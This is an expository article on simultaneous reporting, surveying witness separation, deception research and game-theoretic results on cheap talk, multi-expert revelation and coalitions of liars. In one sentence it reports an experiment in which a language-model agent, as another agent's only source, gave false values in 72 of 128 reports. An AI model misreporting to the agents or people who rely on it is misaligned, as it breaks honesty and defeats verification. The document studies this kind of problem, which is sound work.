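# Simultaneous Reporting as a Check on False Reports

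## What simultaneous reporting is, and what timing changes

Simultaneous reporting is a way of checking people, firms, devices or programs that hold overlapping information and may have reasons to lie about it. Each commits to a report before learning what the others reported, and the recipient then compares the reports. Game theorists study this arrangement, and courts, detectives, auditors and tax offices use versions of it.

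Here, an agent is anyone or anything that holds information and reports it. The verifier (economists often write "receiver" or "principal") receives the reports and compares them. A misreport is a report that differs from what the agent knows or observed. An honest mistake is therefore not a misreport, though the verifier may have trouble telling the two apart.

The idea is at least as old as the story of Susanna in the Book of Daniel, in which two elders accuse a married woman of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates them and asks each one which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an oak, which discredits their accusation. American courts keep witnesses out of the room while others testify for much the same reason. The drafters' note to the federal rule, which the Hawaii State Legislature quotes beside its own identical rule, describes the practice as a means of "discouraging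 and exposing fabrication, inaccuracy, and collusion". Exclusion does little good if the witness can read the transcript that evening. The Federalist Society's *Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* describes an amendment, in force since December 1, 2023, that extends the federal rule to excluded witnesses' access to testimony.

### Knowledge and the clock

Reports are simultaneous, in the sense that matters for strategy, when each witness reports without knowing what the others have reported. Witnesses at a trial can therefore give simultaneous reports even if they testify days apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two competing firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but they are playing a simultaneous-move game as long as neither knows the other's plan when it decides.

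Agent 1 observes *s*₁ and reports *r*₁, and agent 2 observes *s*₂ and reports *r*₂. Under simultaneous reporting, *r*₂ can depend only on *s*₂. Under sequential reporting, agents report in turn and later agents see earlier reports, so *r*₂ can depend on both *s*₂ and *r*₁. In theory, timing matters only because of this extra input.

Csóka and Viczián (2026), in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, use the same restriction in a model where agents repeatedly announce their private preferences. One agent does not know another's report for the current period "unless i and j collude", where i and j are the two agents. In this model, two or more agents collude by sharing all their information with a coordinator, who chooses the reports for the whole group. Csóka and Viczián derive payment rules under which honest reporting guarantees each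 agent a certain expected benefit whatever the others do, and they claim this only for simultaneous reports.

Many real reports fit neither pattern neatly. In asynchronous reporting, reports arrive at unpredictable times, and the verifier cannot tell a late report from a withheld one. An agent may therefore be able to wait, pretend its report was delayed, and see the others' reports before committing to its own. To prevent this, distant parties sometimes exchange locked or encrypted reports before anyone opens one. In partial reporting, only some agents report, or agents report only some of what they know.

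"At the same time" can also mean that all the reports describe the world at one instant, whenever the agents send them. This is called same-moment reporting here. Suppose two warehouse managers send sealed stock counts, the first taken on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and a truck carries fifty crates from the first warehouse to the second overnight. The reports are simultaneous, because neither manager saw the other's figure, but the total is fifty too high even though both counts are correct. Reports can also be same-moment without being simultaneous, as when both counts describe midnight on December 31 but one manager reads the other's figure before filing.

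### Two accomplices and five questions

Ruth and Owen falsely claim to have spent an evening together in a restaurant. They have agreed on the outline of the story, but a detective asks five questions they did not prepare for, such as which wall their table was against. Each question has four equally plausible answers.

If the detective questions them separately, Owen's guess matches Ruth's answer with probability 1/4 on each question, whatever she said. They match on all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1/1024. If Owen hears Ruth's answers first, he can repeat them and match every time.

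The figure of 1/1024 depends heavily on the answers being equally plausible. Suppose each question has one obvious answer, which each liar picks 70 percent of the time, and that each liar picks each of the other three 10 percent of the time. The chance of a match on one question rises from 0.25 to 0.52, and the chance of five matches rises about fortyfold, to almost 4 percent. Chance matches also become more likely if the detective gets answers to only two of the five questions, since a guessing pair then succeeds one time in sixteen even when the answers are equally plausible.

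Honest pairs can also give answers that don't match, because people who really did dine together forget things. If an honest pair agrees on each question with probability 0.9, it matches on all five only 59 percent of the time, so a detective who required five matches would suspect about two in five honest pairs. Requiring at least three matches is more sensible, because over 99 percent of honest pairs would pass, though so would about 10 percent of the guessing liars.

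Psychologists have run similar experiments. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of lying in groups, most of them with pairs. (The paper uses "simultaneously" for interviewing people together in one room, the opposite of its meaning here.) Liars who had planned together often gave accounts as consistent as those of honest groups, and sometimes more consistent. The proposed explanation is that liars repeat a script while honest people reconstruct a memory, and memories gain and lose details. In one study, observers asked to judge adults by their consistency were right between 52.5 and 70 percent of the time, which at the low end is little better than chance.

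Unexpected questions made lies easier to detect. In one experiment, researchers interviewed the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other less than honest pairs did, but only on questions they had not anticipated, such as those about the layout of the place. Accuracy in telling liars from truth-tellers ranged from 60 to 80 percent. Finding unexpected questions takes some thought. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* discusses work by Clemens and colleagues, who argue that liars prepare for questions about what they intended to do and neglect questions about how they planned it. For example, a liar whose cover story is a shopping trip will have a list of purchases ready but may not know what order to buy them in.

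Even the better results are a long way from 1023 in 1024. Real questions have obvious answers, and real witnesses misremember.

### Detection, identification and deterrence

When Ruth says the north wall and Owen says the south, the detective knows that at least one answer is false. This is called detection. Identification, which means knowing whose report is false, requires more evidence than the two contradictory reports. If a third agent who saw the same thing also reports, and only one of the three is lying, the false report is the one that differs from the other two. A lie by one agent while all others tell the truth is called a lone misreport, or a unilateral deviation in game theory. If two of the three collude, trusting the majority leads the detective to blame the honest agent.

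A false reporter can sometimes be identified even when there are only two agents. In *Identifying the Deviator*, Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) first consider Alice and Bob, who take turns announcing the results of coin tosses. Each sees the other's earlier results, and either could be making theirs up. Alon and colleagues prove that if the joint record fails a statistical test that honest tosses would almost surely pass, an outside observer can name the cheat from the record alone. The observer uses what they call a blame function, which assigns every failed record to one player. If honest play by *n* players fails the test with probability below ε, some blame function accuses an innocent player with probability at most 2√((*n* − 1)ε). For two players and ε of one in ten thousand, the bound is 2 percent.

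The theorem holds even though Alice and Bob watch each other, so it does not require simultaneity. It relies on the observer knowing the exact random rule that each player should follow, and on the assumption that only one player departs from it. A detective asking about a dinner has no such rule. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) shows that in games whose state the players know only imperfectly, identifying the deviator is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves the problem in every case.

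A check deters lying when it makes lying unprofitable. Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gains *G* and a detected lie loses *L*, and that the check catches a lie with probability *p*. Lying then yields (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, so it is unprofitable when *L* is larger than *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If Ruth and Owen are kept apart and have to guess, *p* is 1023/1024, and a penalty of about a thousandth of the gain is enough. If Owen hears Ruth first, *p* is zero and no penalty deters them. Some agents need no penalty beyond detection itself. Yamashita and Yasunaga, for example, design a protocol for computer networks around a "timid" adversary, one who wants to attack but prefers to go undetected.

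Whether an agent gains by lying depends on what the other agents do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a truthful equilibrium, no agent gains by lying if it expects all the others to be honest. However, two agents may still gain by lying together, and the same rules may have other equilibria in which everybody lies.

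A badly chosen penalty can also make reports agree regardless of the truth. In economist Kaushik Basu's parable, the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline damages two identical antiques and asks each owner separately what they were worth. If the claims match, it pays them in full. If they differ, it treats the lower claim as true and pays both owners that amount, adding a reward for the lower claimant and subtracting a penalty from the higher. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, ran a version with claims from 4 to 8 in steps of 0.5, and a reward and penalty of 1. If both owners claim 8, either can get 8.5 by claiming 7.5 instead. Each owner gains by undercutting any claim above 4, so in the only equilibrium both claim 4, whatever the antiques were worth.

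Capra and colleagues tested whether the order of moves matters when nobody can see anyone else's move. By the definition above, it should not. But among their 108 participants, those who claimed first asked for 5.57 on average and those who claimed second asked for 6.14, and 37 percent of first movers chose the minimum, compared with 15 percent of second movers. This is one experiment with a modest effect (p = 0.039 for the difference in claims), and a trust game played by the same people showed no effect of order, so it is not a reason to give up the definition. A verifier dealing with people might still prefer not to tell them who goes first.

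### When speaking second gains nothing

Owen benefits from hearing Ruth first because he can match his story to hers. Now suppose that Ruth is honest, that both of them know the table stood against the north wall, and that only Owen wants the detective to believe it was the south wall. He already knows what she will say, so hearing her first tells him nothing new, and "south" contradicts her whether he reports before her, after her or in a sealed envelope. Going first does not help him either, since Ruth will not change her answer to match his.

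The advantage returns when agents are unsure what others will report. Suppose two assessors value a house for a bank that accepts any two valuations no more than $10,000 apart. The honest assessor's valuation is equally likely to be $95,000, $100,000 or $105,000, and the dishonest assessor wants the highest valuation that will pass. If the dishonest assessor doesn't know the honest valuation, the highest claim certain to pass is $105,000. If the dishonest assessor hears it first, they can add $10,000, which always passes and averages $110,000. Timing therefore matters when agents are unsure of one another's reports or when liars have to align their stories.

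Simultaneous reports do not necessarily serve the verifier better. In models where agents, called senders, decide how much to reveal, the answer varies with the assumptions. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that when one sender's gain is another's loss, simultaneous play can force full revelation in every equilibrium, even when each possible speaking order has some equilibrium in which something stays hidden. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds the comparison "generally ambiguous" when disclosure is costly and senders may stay silent. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) finds that when each sender knows only part of the facts, the order matters if their interests conflict and the one who signals second can make a credible threat.

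Timing may not matter when many people take part. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, showed that with many semi-anonymous players (roughly, players who care how many others do something, not which ones), the equilibria of a simultaneous game remain equilibria even if people move in turn, see some of one another's choices, or revise their own.

### Three conditions

Comparing simultaneous reports can catch or deter a liar only if the agents' information overlaps, a mismatch has consequences, and the agents do not coordinate.

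Reports can be compared only where they overlap. In one experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language-model agent was another agent's only source for the values of cells in a grid, so the recipient had no other reports to check against. Of the 128 reports, 72 were false.

The consequence may be a fine, a lost fee or a verifier's refusal to act on the reports. Its size matters less than which way it pushes the reports. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a real penalty pushes both owners toward the same low number.

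Coordination is the hardest of the three to rule out. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020) considers "parallel monitoring", for example by several laboratories that test their own samples independently and report simultaneously to one agency. Laboratories are fairly easy to separate, but investigators at a crime scene can pass word to one another directly or through the witnesses, and an authority with a stake in the result can quietly help their reports agree. Even when monitors are perfectly separated, there are still equilibria in which they all follow a sequence of reports fixed in advance. People who expect to be separated can also prepare for it. Vernham and colleagues describe an Al Qaeda training manual, found by Manchester police in 2000, that has group members practice answers to the questions they expect, on the assumption that they will be interrogated one at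 a time.

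## Experts who all know the same fact

Suppose a verifier wants to choose a number from 0 to 10 that matches a true value it cannot observe. Several experts know the value exactly, but each has a bias. An expert with an upward bias of 1 wants the verifier to choose the truth plus 1, and loses more the further the choice is from that point. The experts' reports are cheap talk: there is no direct penalty for sending any report, and nobody can prove that a report is true. The verifier cannot commit to a response in advance, so it must choose the best number given what it believes after hearing the reports.

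Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who introduced this kind of model in 1982, showed that no equilibrium with a single biased expert fully reveals the truth. If the verifier believed the report, an expert with an upward bias of 1 who knew that the truth was 3 would report 4. Adding experts can make full revelation possible, because the verifier can compare their reports.

### Three or more experts

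With three or more experts, the verifier can adopt whatever value at least *n* − 1 of the *n* experts report. Two values can't both qualify, because that would take 2(*n* − 1) reports, which is more than *n* when *n* is at least 3.

Suppose the truth is 7 and two of three experts report it. The third wants the verifier to choose 9, but the verifier chooses 7 whether the third expert reports 7, 9, 10 or 0. The same is true for each of the others, so an expert who expects the rest to be honest gains nothing by lying, however large the bias. It is reasonable for the verifier to believe the majority, because reports of 7, 7 and 9 require one liar if the truth is 7, but two liars telling the same lie if the truth is 9.

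The rule removes the benefit of lying but doesn't punish it. An expert whose report changes nothing is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a small bribe would be enough to persuade the expert to lie. The chance that another expert has made an honest mistake might also be enough, since all three reports could then differ and the lie could affect the outcome. A small fine for disagreeing with the others would give each expert a reason to be honest, provided the others are honest.

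If the other experts aren't honest, the fine makes things worse, because the same rule also allows an equilibrium in which everyone tells the same lie. Suppose the truth is 7 and all three experts add 2, so the verifier hears 9 from each. An expert who reported 7 instead would change nothing, because the other two would still say 9. A verifier that applies the rule mechanically chooses 9, but one that understands that the experts are adding 2 subtracts it and recovers the truth.

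But suppose all three experts report 5 whatever the truth is. Their reports then carry no information, and if every value was equally likely to begin with, the verifier's best guess is still 5. No expert can do better by changing only their own report, so this is an equilibrium even if the verifier knows exactly what the experts are doing. Game theorists call this babbling.

The rule also requires exact agreement, which is hard to achieve when experts are measuring something. If the true value is 7 and three honest experts report 6.9, 7.0 and 7.2, no two reports match and the rule produces no result. The verifier could use the middle report instead. A lone liar could then move the result only as far as one of the other two reports, so smaller measurement errors would reduce the possible gain from lying but not eliminate it.

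### Two experts and a conflict

With two experts, *n* − 1 is 1, so each report qualifies by itself. If expert 1 reports 7 and expert 2 reports 3, the verifier knows that somebody has lied but not who. It can still deter both experts from lying if it has a response that neither wants to provoke.

Call the reports *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, positive for upward and negative for downward. If only one expert has lied, either *r*₂ is true and expert 1 lied, or *r*₁ is true and expert 2 lied. In the first case, honesty would have led the verifier to choose *r*₂, which is a distance |*b*₁| from expert 1's ideal of *r*₂ + *b*₁. The lie does not pay if the verifier's action *y* is at least that far away:

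|*y* − (*r*₂ + *b*₁)| ≥ |*b*₁|

For expert 2, in the case where *r*₁ is true, the condition is:

|*y* − (*r*₁ + *b*₂)| ≥ |*b*₂|

The verifier does not know which case it is in, so a single action has to satisfy both conditions. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that two experts can reveal the truth in equilibrium exactly when such an action exists for every possible pair of conflicting reports. (They measure losses by squared distance, which ranks certain outcomes in the same order.)

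Now let expert 1 want the truth plus *b* and expert 2 the truth minus *b*, with reports of 7 and 3.

| *b* | Actions that reward expert 1 if 3 is true | Actions that reward expert 2 if 7 is true | Actions that deter both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 3 and 5 | between 5 and 7 | 0 to 3, exactly 5, and 7 to 10 |
| 3 | between 3 and 9 | between 1 and 7 | 0 to 1, and 9 to 10 |
| 6 | anything above 3 | anything below 7 | none |

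When *b* is 1, action 3 deters both experts from lying. If the truth is 3, expert 1 gains nothing by lying. If the truth is 7, expert 2 wants 6, but lying leads to 3, which is three away from 6, while honesty would have led to 7, which is one away. When *b* is 6, even the actions at the ends of the scale fail to deter both experts. Action 0 would please expert 2, who wants 1 if the truth is 7, and action 10 would please expert 1, who wants 9 if the truth is 3.

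At *b* = 3, the verifier can punish a conflict between 7 and 3, but not one in which expert 1 reports 5.5 and expert 2 reports 4.5. Expert 1 would welcome any action above 4.5 and expert 2 any action below 5.5, so no action punishes both. Small disagreements near the middle are the hardest to punish, because neither end of the scale is far enough away. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2002, gives the general condition. When the biases are opposed, full revelation is impossible exactly when they add up to more than half the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10 with equal biases, the limit is 2.5 each.

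If both experts are biased upward, the verifier can take the lower report, however large the biases. An expert who exaggerates alone changes nothing, because the verifier uses the other's honest, lower report. An expert who understates moves the result further below what they want. Experts who confer beforehand can defeat this rule by exaggerating together. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) credits the observation to the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, who made it while studying experts who speak in turn.

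### Why both experts must report at once

Both experts know the truth, so each can predict the other's honest report without hearing it. The timing of the reports matters because neither can predict the other's lie.

Suppose the truth is 3, both experts want the verifier to choose 4, and the verifier chooses the lower report. If expert 1 reports 4 while expert 2, expecting expert 1 to be honest, reports 3, the verifier chooses 3. But if expert 2 hears the 4 before replying, they can repeat it, and the verifier chooses 4 even though the experts made no agreement.

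Speaking in turn also causes problems when the experts have opposite biases. Suppose expert 1 wants the verifier's action to equal the truth plus 1, expert 2 wants it to equal the truth minus 1, and expert 1 speaks first and reports 1. If the report is true, expert 2 wants 0, so any action below 1 would reward them for contradicting it. To keep expert 2 honest, the verifier must therefore never choose an action below 1 after this report, whatever expert 2 replies. But then expert 1 can also report 1 when the truth is 0.5. Expert 2 wants -0.5 but can't get anything below 1, so they accept the false report.

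If the experts report simultaneously, the verifier could respond to conflicting reports of 1 and 0.5 by choosing 10, which both experts would hate. Expert 2 would trigger this punishment by reporting honestly, without knowing that the reports conflict. An expert who has already heard the report of 1 won't trigger it.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, prove that when a verifier consults two experts in sequence, no equilibrium reveals the truth completely. If the experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. The same two experts can reveal everything, however, if they report simultaneously. If the experts have opposite biases, consulting both in sequence always helps, and a longer debate that allows rebuttal can lead them to reveal the whole truth.

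Extra rounds can help simultaneous reporters too. Ambrus and Takahashi note that later rounds can make the consequences of a lie random, which experts with squared losses dislike. But on a bounded scale, if one round fails for all sufficiently large biases, then no number of rounds works once the biases are large enough.

### What the verifier has to believe

To choose 10 after hearing 1 and 0.5, the verifier would have to believe that the truth is 10, although both experts put it at 1 or below. This belief is odd, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard solution concept for these games, permits it. The concept requires the verifier to use Bayes' rule only on reports that can occur in equilibrium. Honest experts who know the same fact never disagree, so conflicting reports have probability zero, and the verifier may believe anything after seeing them.

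Some equilibria depend on such beliefs. For example, opposed biases of 2.5 each are the largest that still allow full revelation on the scale from 0 to 10. With these biases, if expert 1 reports 5.2 and expert 2 reports 5.1, only actions from 0 to 0.2 deter both experts. If they report 4.9 and 4.8, only actions from 9.8 to 10 do. The verifier therefore has to move from one end of the scale to the other when two nearly identical reports change slightly.

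Battaglini calls such beliefs ad hoc and tests the equilibria by adding rare mistakes. Each expert has a small chance of seeing a random value instead of the truth, without realizing it. Honest experts can now disagree, so Bayes' rule applies to every conflict. If one expert reports 7 and the other reports 3, the truth is equally likely to be either number, provided that all values are equally likely and both experts are equally prone to error. A verifier that minimizes squared distance therefore chooses 5.

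If the verifier splits the difference between two reports, an expert can gain by lying. Suppose the truth is 3 and expert 1 wants the verifier to choose 4. If expert 2 reports 3, expert 1 can report 5, and the verifier will choose 4. Battaglini proves that on a single scale, no fully revealing equilibrium with truthful reports survives these mistakes, whatever the experts' biases. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium survives at all.

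The lower-report rule also fails this test, since the verifier chooses 3 after hearing 7 and 3. It does pass a weaker test. Meyer and colleagues call a response robust if nearly matching reports always lead to an action close to both. Under the lower-report rule, reports of 5.2 and 5.1 lead to 5.1, so a small honest mistake does little damage. However, this weaker test assumes that nobody has allowed for mistakes in advance. The rule may suit an office that follows a fixed procedure, but a verifier that knows how often its experts err would have reason to abandon it.

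A third expert makes the verifier's belief much easier to defend. If the experts report 7, 7 and 3, one random error is far more likely than two identical ones, so the verifier still has good reason to choose 7.

### Questions with more than one part

When a decision has several parts, the verifier can sometimes avoid conflicts altogether. Ambrus and Takahashi describe a policymaker dividing a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education and a right-wing analyst too much on the military. The policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. Neither analyst gains by lying about the figure they control.

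Battaglini shows that full revelation is possible with two experts and a two-part decision whenever the experts' biases do not lie along the same line. The verifier uses each expert's report only in the direction at right angles to that expert's bias. Any two reports are compatible, so the verifier never faces an unexpected conflict, and the equilibrium survives rare mistakes. With an extra condition on the experts' preferences, the result also holds when they speak in turn. The published version, Battaglini (2002), concludes that full revelation is "generically possible", meaning outside exceptional cases, however large the conflict of interest.

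This safeguard relies on the verifier knowing the direction of each expert's bias, not on comparing the two reports. Meyer and colleagues point out that the construction fails if the verifier is unsure of those directions or if some policies are not feasible.

The budget example shows why feasibility matters. If the right-wing analyst puts education at 70 percent of the budget and the left-wing analyst puts the military at 40 percent, the figures total 110 percent and cannot both be right. The policymaker then needs a way to punish conflicting reports again. Putting the whole budget into healthcare would work, because it is the worst outcome for both analysts along the direction of their bias. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that in a bounded space, full revelation is possible for arbitrarily large biases exactly when the experts share such a worst outcome.

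If the experts' biases point in different directions, such a point can exist only at a corner. On a disc of radius 1, which has no corners, these experts can reveal everything only if neither bias is larger than 1, and even then the punishments have to be extreme. Ambrus and Takahashi show that on any bounded two-dimensional region with a smooth edge, no robust equilibrium fully reveals the truth unless the biases point in exactly the same direction, no matter how small the biases are.

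Still, where a corner does allow full revelation for biases of any size, the punishment need not be drastic. Meyer and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is convex and biases may be arbitrarily large, a robust fully revealing equilibrium exists whenever any fully revealing equilibrium does. Their equilibrium uses the min rule, which extends taking the lower report to more than one dimension. In the budget example, each analyst reports both figures, and the policymaker takes the lower education figure and the lower military figure and gives the rest to healthcare. If the analysts disagree slightly, healthcare gets slightly more than it should.

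### Splitting one number between two experts

*Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) describes a way to ask separate questions about a single number. Suppose the truth is 437 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Expert 1 reports the tens digit, 3. Expert 2 adds the hundreds digit to the tens digit and reports the last digit of the sum, 7. The verifier subtracts 3 from 7 to get the hundreds digit, 4 (adding 10 if the result is negative). It now knows that the truth lies between 430 and 440, and chooses 435.

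If expert 2 simply reported the hundreds digit, expert 1 could shift the verifier's action by as little as 10. Under the actual scheme, if expert 1 reports 4 instead of 3, the verifier calculates a hundreds digit of 3 and chooses 345. Any lie by one expert moves the action by at least 90. An expert with a bias of up to 40 in either direction therefore does no better by lying, and the verifier is never off by more than 5.

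Every pair of digits points to some range of ten, so no pair of reports is unexpected. The scheme can therefore withstand rare mistakes that would ruin a scheme based on punishing conflicts. Ambrus and Lu prove that the verifier can get as close to the truth as it likes if the scale is large enough relative to the biases and mistakes are rare enough. This is compatible with Battaglini's negative result, which concerns exact revelation.

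The scheme is much more fragile if the experts' readings are always slightly off. Suppose the truth is 440, expert 1 sees 439 and expert 2 sees 441. They honestly report 3 and 8, and the verifier chooses 535. Experts whose readings fall near a boundary then have reason to second-guess those readings, and the adjustments can spread until the scheme fails.

Ambrus and Lu leave open how much, in general, a single round of direct reports can reveal under this kind of noise. They find equilibria that reveal at least one expert's reading exactly if a neutral mediator collects the reports or, under stricter assumptions, if the experts report twice. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to hold under a broad class of beliefs about the noise and finds that full revelation then fails, even on a very large scale.

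### When lying costs something

All these results assume that a source loses nothing by lying. In practice, a false claim may harm a newspaper's or litigant's reputation or get it into legal trouble, and a bigger one may do more harm. Suppose a source would gain 4 from getting its way, and would lose the square of the size of its misreport. It will never exaggerate by more than 2, because it would lose more from a larger lie than it could gain. The verifier can therefore draw some conclusions from a report even without a second source.

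*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two sources with opposite biases that report simultaneously to a verifier who chooses between two options. Fully revealing equilibria exist here too, but they again rest on sudden jumps in belief after the reports conflict, and Battaglini's test with rare mistakes eliminates them. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, both sources tell the truth when the facts clearly favor one option. In closer cases, each source sometimes lies, so the verifier learns the exact truth only some of the time.

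Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask whether adding the second source helps the verifier. The answer depends on what the verifier believes after unexpected reports. A sufficiently skeptical verifier can get almost full information from one source, and may do worse with two. An analyst could reach either conclusion by choosing a favorable equilibrium for one arrangement and an unfavorable one for the other, so Sanesi and Vaccari apply the same restriction on beliefs to both. They find that an opposed second source helps the verifier if that source loses enough by lying. It can then mislead only a little, but its reports still limit how much the first source can mislead.

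Making experts pay for lies also removes one of the bad equilibria of cheap talk. When talk is free, an expert whom the verifier ignores may as well babble, which makes the verifier right to ignore them. An ignored expert who has to pay for lies will tell the truth to save money, which gives the verifier a reason to listen.

### Experts who choose what to learn

In the models so far, the experts know the fact from the start. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), two experts with identical preferences first choose what to investigate. The verifier sees which investigations they chose but not the results. If both choose the same investigation, they see the same result, so any mismatch between their reports shows that at least one of them lied.

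In their example, the verifier initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.45. The investigation produces one of two equally likely results, which would move the probability to 0.3 or 0.6. The verifier would take one action at 0.3 and another at 0.6, but the experts would prefer these actions swapped, so a lone expert would misreport. With two experts, the verifier responds to mismatched reports by settling on a probability of 0.4 and randomizing between two other actions. Whichever result the experts saw, they like this less than what they would have gotten by reporting honestly.

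A belief of 0.4 is much easier to accept than one at the end of the scale. It lies between the two reported results and means thinking the lower one is twice as likely to be true. But nothing in the reports supports that weighting. If the verifier thought both experts equally likely to have lied, its belief would be 0.45.

Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment always exists for the investigation the experts would choose if they could commit to reporting it honestly, but it may not exist for other investigations. In the same example, an investigation that settled the question completely would not produce honest reports, because the verifier's best action would then be the worst one for the experts, and no punishment could be harsher. The verifier can therefore get honest reports from an investigation that the experts chose to suit themselves.

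## Private reports against open argument when experts can confer

The experts in the last section chose their reports alone. Colleagues in a company can usually talk first, and this changes which arrangement works best. Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations* (2026) compares private, simultaneous reports with public reports made in turn. It concludes that when informed people can confer, a verifier should listen to two opponents argue in the open.

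Suppose a company's board must launch a product or drop it. The product would earn a profit of *θ* million dollars, where a negative *θ* means a loss, and the board wants to launch if *θ* is zero or more. The board doesn't know *θ*, but the department heads do. The head of sales wants a launch whatever the profit would be, and the head of finance never wants one. Each values getting their way at 10. Honest reports are free, but a misreport costs 1 for every million by which it differs from the truth, perhaps in staff time spent doctoring the figures.

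Neither of them can afford to misstate the profit by more than 10 million. Vaccari calls the most extreme report that a person could afford their reach. If the product would lose 4 million, the reach of the head of sales is a claimed profit of 6 million. (Vaccari's own example is a trial, with a gain of 1 instead of 10. The general model allows other cost functions, as long as bigger lies cost more, and stakes that vary with the facts.)

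An arrangement is efficient, in Vaccari's sense, if it has an equilibrium in which the board always chooses correctly and nobody incurs the cost of lying. Since every lie has a cost, everyone must always tell the truth in that equilibrium.

### One source

If the board consults only the head of sales and believes her, she will lie whenever the loss would be less than 10 million. When the true figure is -4, for example, she can claim that the product would break even, which costs her 4 and gains her 10.

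The board could respond by launching only if she claims a profit of at least 10 million. She can't afford that claim if the product would lose money, so the board would always choose correctly. But if the true profit were 3 million, she would have to claim 10 million to get the launch, and would spend 7 million on a lie that doesn't deceive the board. Vaccari proves that no equilibrium with a single biased source is efficient.

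### Several sources who don't confer

If a head of marketing also wants a launch, the board can question the two heads separately and launch only if their reports match and show no loss. If the true figure is -4 and the head of marketing reports it, a head of sales who claims that the product would break even pays 4 and gets nothing, because the reports don't match. Both therefore do best to tell the truth if they expect the other to, and nobody wastes anything when they do.

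The cost of lying also gives each source a reason to be honest even when a lie would change nothing, which the majority rule for cheap talk didn't provide. The board's suspicion of mismatched reports is reasonable because both sources would like to exaggerate. A board that used the lower figure would also get honest reports.

Two opponents are harder to handle, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose the head of sales reports 2 and the head of finance reports -2. If the board responds by launching the product, the head of sales can gain by reporting 2 when the truth is -2, losing 4 from the false report but gaining 10 from the launch. If the board drops the product, the head of finance can gain in the same way by reporting -2 when the truth is 2. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because an even chance of gaining 10 is still worth more than 4. In the last section, the verifier could sometimes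 respond to conflicting reports with an action that both experts disliked, but launching or dropping the product always pleases one of these two.

A third source makes honesty possible again, through the majority rule.

### A test for agreements that nobody can enforce

Suppose the heads of sales and marketing have lunch together before they report. They can discuss their plans, but neither can hold the other to a promise, so any agreement has to be self-enforcing. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) introduced a test for such situations.

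*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) defines an equilibrium as coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing change of plan that makes all its members better off. The paper defines self-enforcing changes by group size, starting with one person. A change by one person is always self-enforcing, since it needs nobody else's cooperation. A change by a pair is self-enforcing if neither member would gain by then breaking it. A change by a group of three is self-enforcing if no single member or pair has a further self-enforcing change that benefits everyone making it. The same rule extends to larger groups.

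A stricter standard, strong equilibrium, requires that no group can change strategies together in a way that benefits all its members, even if they wouldn't stick to the change. In Moreno and Wooders's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 1 each if they cooperate and 0 each if they defect, but a player who defects alone gets 2. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because either player would break a promise to cooperate, but it is not a strong equilibrium because both would prefer to cooperate.

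Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In one of Moreno and Wooders's examples, three players each show heads or tails. The first two win a penny each if all three coins match, and otherwise lose a penny each to the third. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the first two could do better by agreeing on which side to show.

### Allies who agree on a lie

The heads of sales and marketing can now agree to both say the product would break even when it would lose 4 million. Each loses 4 and gains 10, for a net gain of 6. If one of them tells the truth instead, the reports don't match, the board drops the product, and she ends up with 0. Neither wants to back out, so the agreement is self-enforcing. The board's suspicion of mismatched reports, which deterred each of them from lying alone, now deters each from telling the truth alone.

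Adding people from the other side doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two department heads who want a launch both report 2, and two who oppose it both report -2. The board must side with one pair, and that pair can agree to lie when the other pair's figure is true. Vaccari proves that no efficient equilibrium with simultaneous reports is coalition-proof, whatever the mix of interests.

The board could instead make the allies speak publicly, one at a time. Suppose three department heads want a launch, the true figure is -4, and the board still insists on matching reports. The three agree that each will claim that the product would break even, provided that everyone before them has done so. Working backward from the last speaker shows why they will keep to the plan:

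1. The third speaker has heard two claims of 0. Repeating the claim costs 4 and secures the launch, for a net gain of 6. Any other report makes the board drop the product, so the speaker gets 0 at best.
2. The second speaker has heard one claim of 0 and knows that the third speaker will repeat it if the second does. The choice is again between 6 and at most 0.
3. The first speaker knows that the other two will follow, and faces the same choice.

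The same reasoning works for any number of allies. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022), a draft of the same paper, makes this argument with everybody telling the same lie. Under other rules, a member might be able to save money by telling a slightly smaller lie than agreed. The published proof therefore has the group consider every set of false reports that would win and leave all its members better off. From these, the group picks the ones cheapest for the first speaker, then the cheapest of those for the second, and so on. Nobody can then tell a smaller lie without losing the launch.

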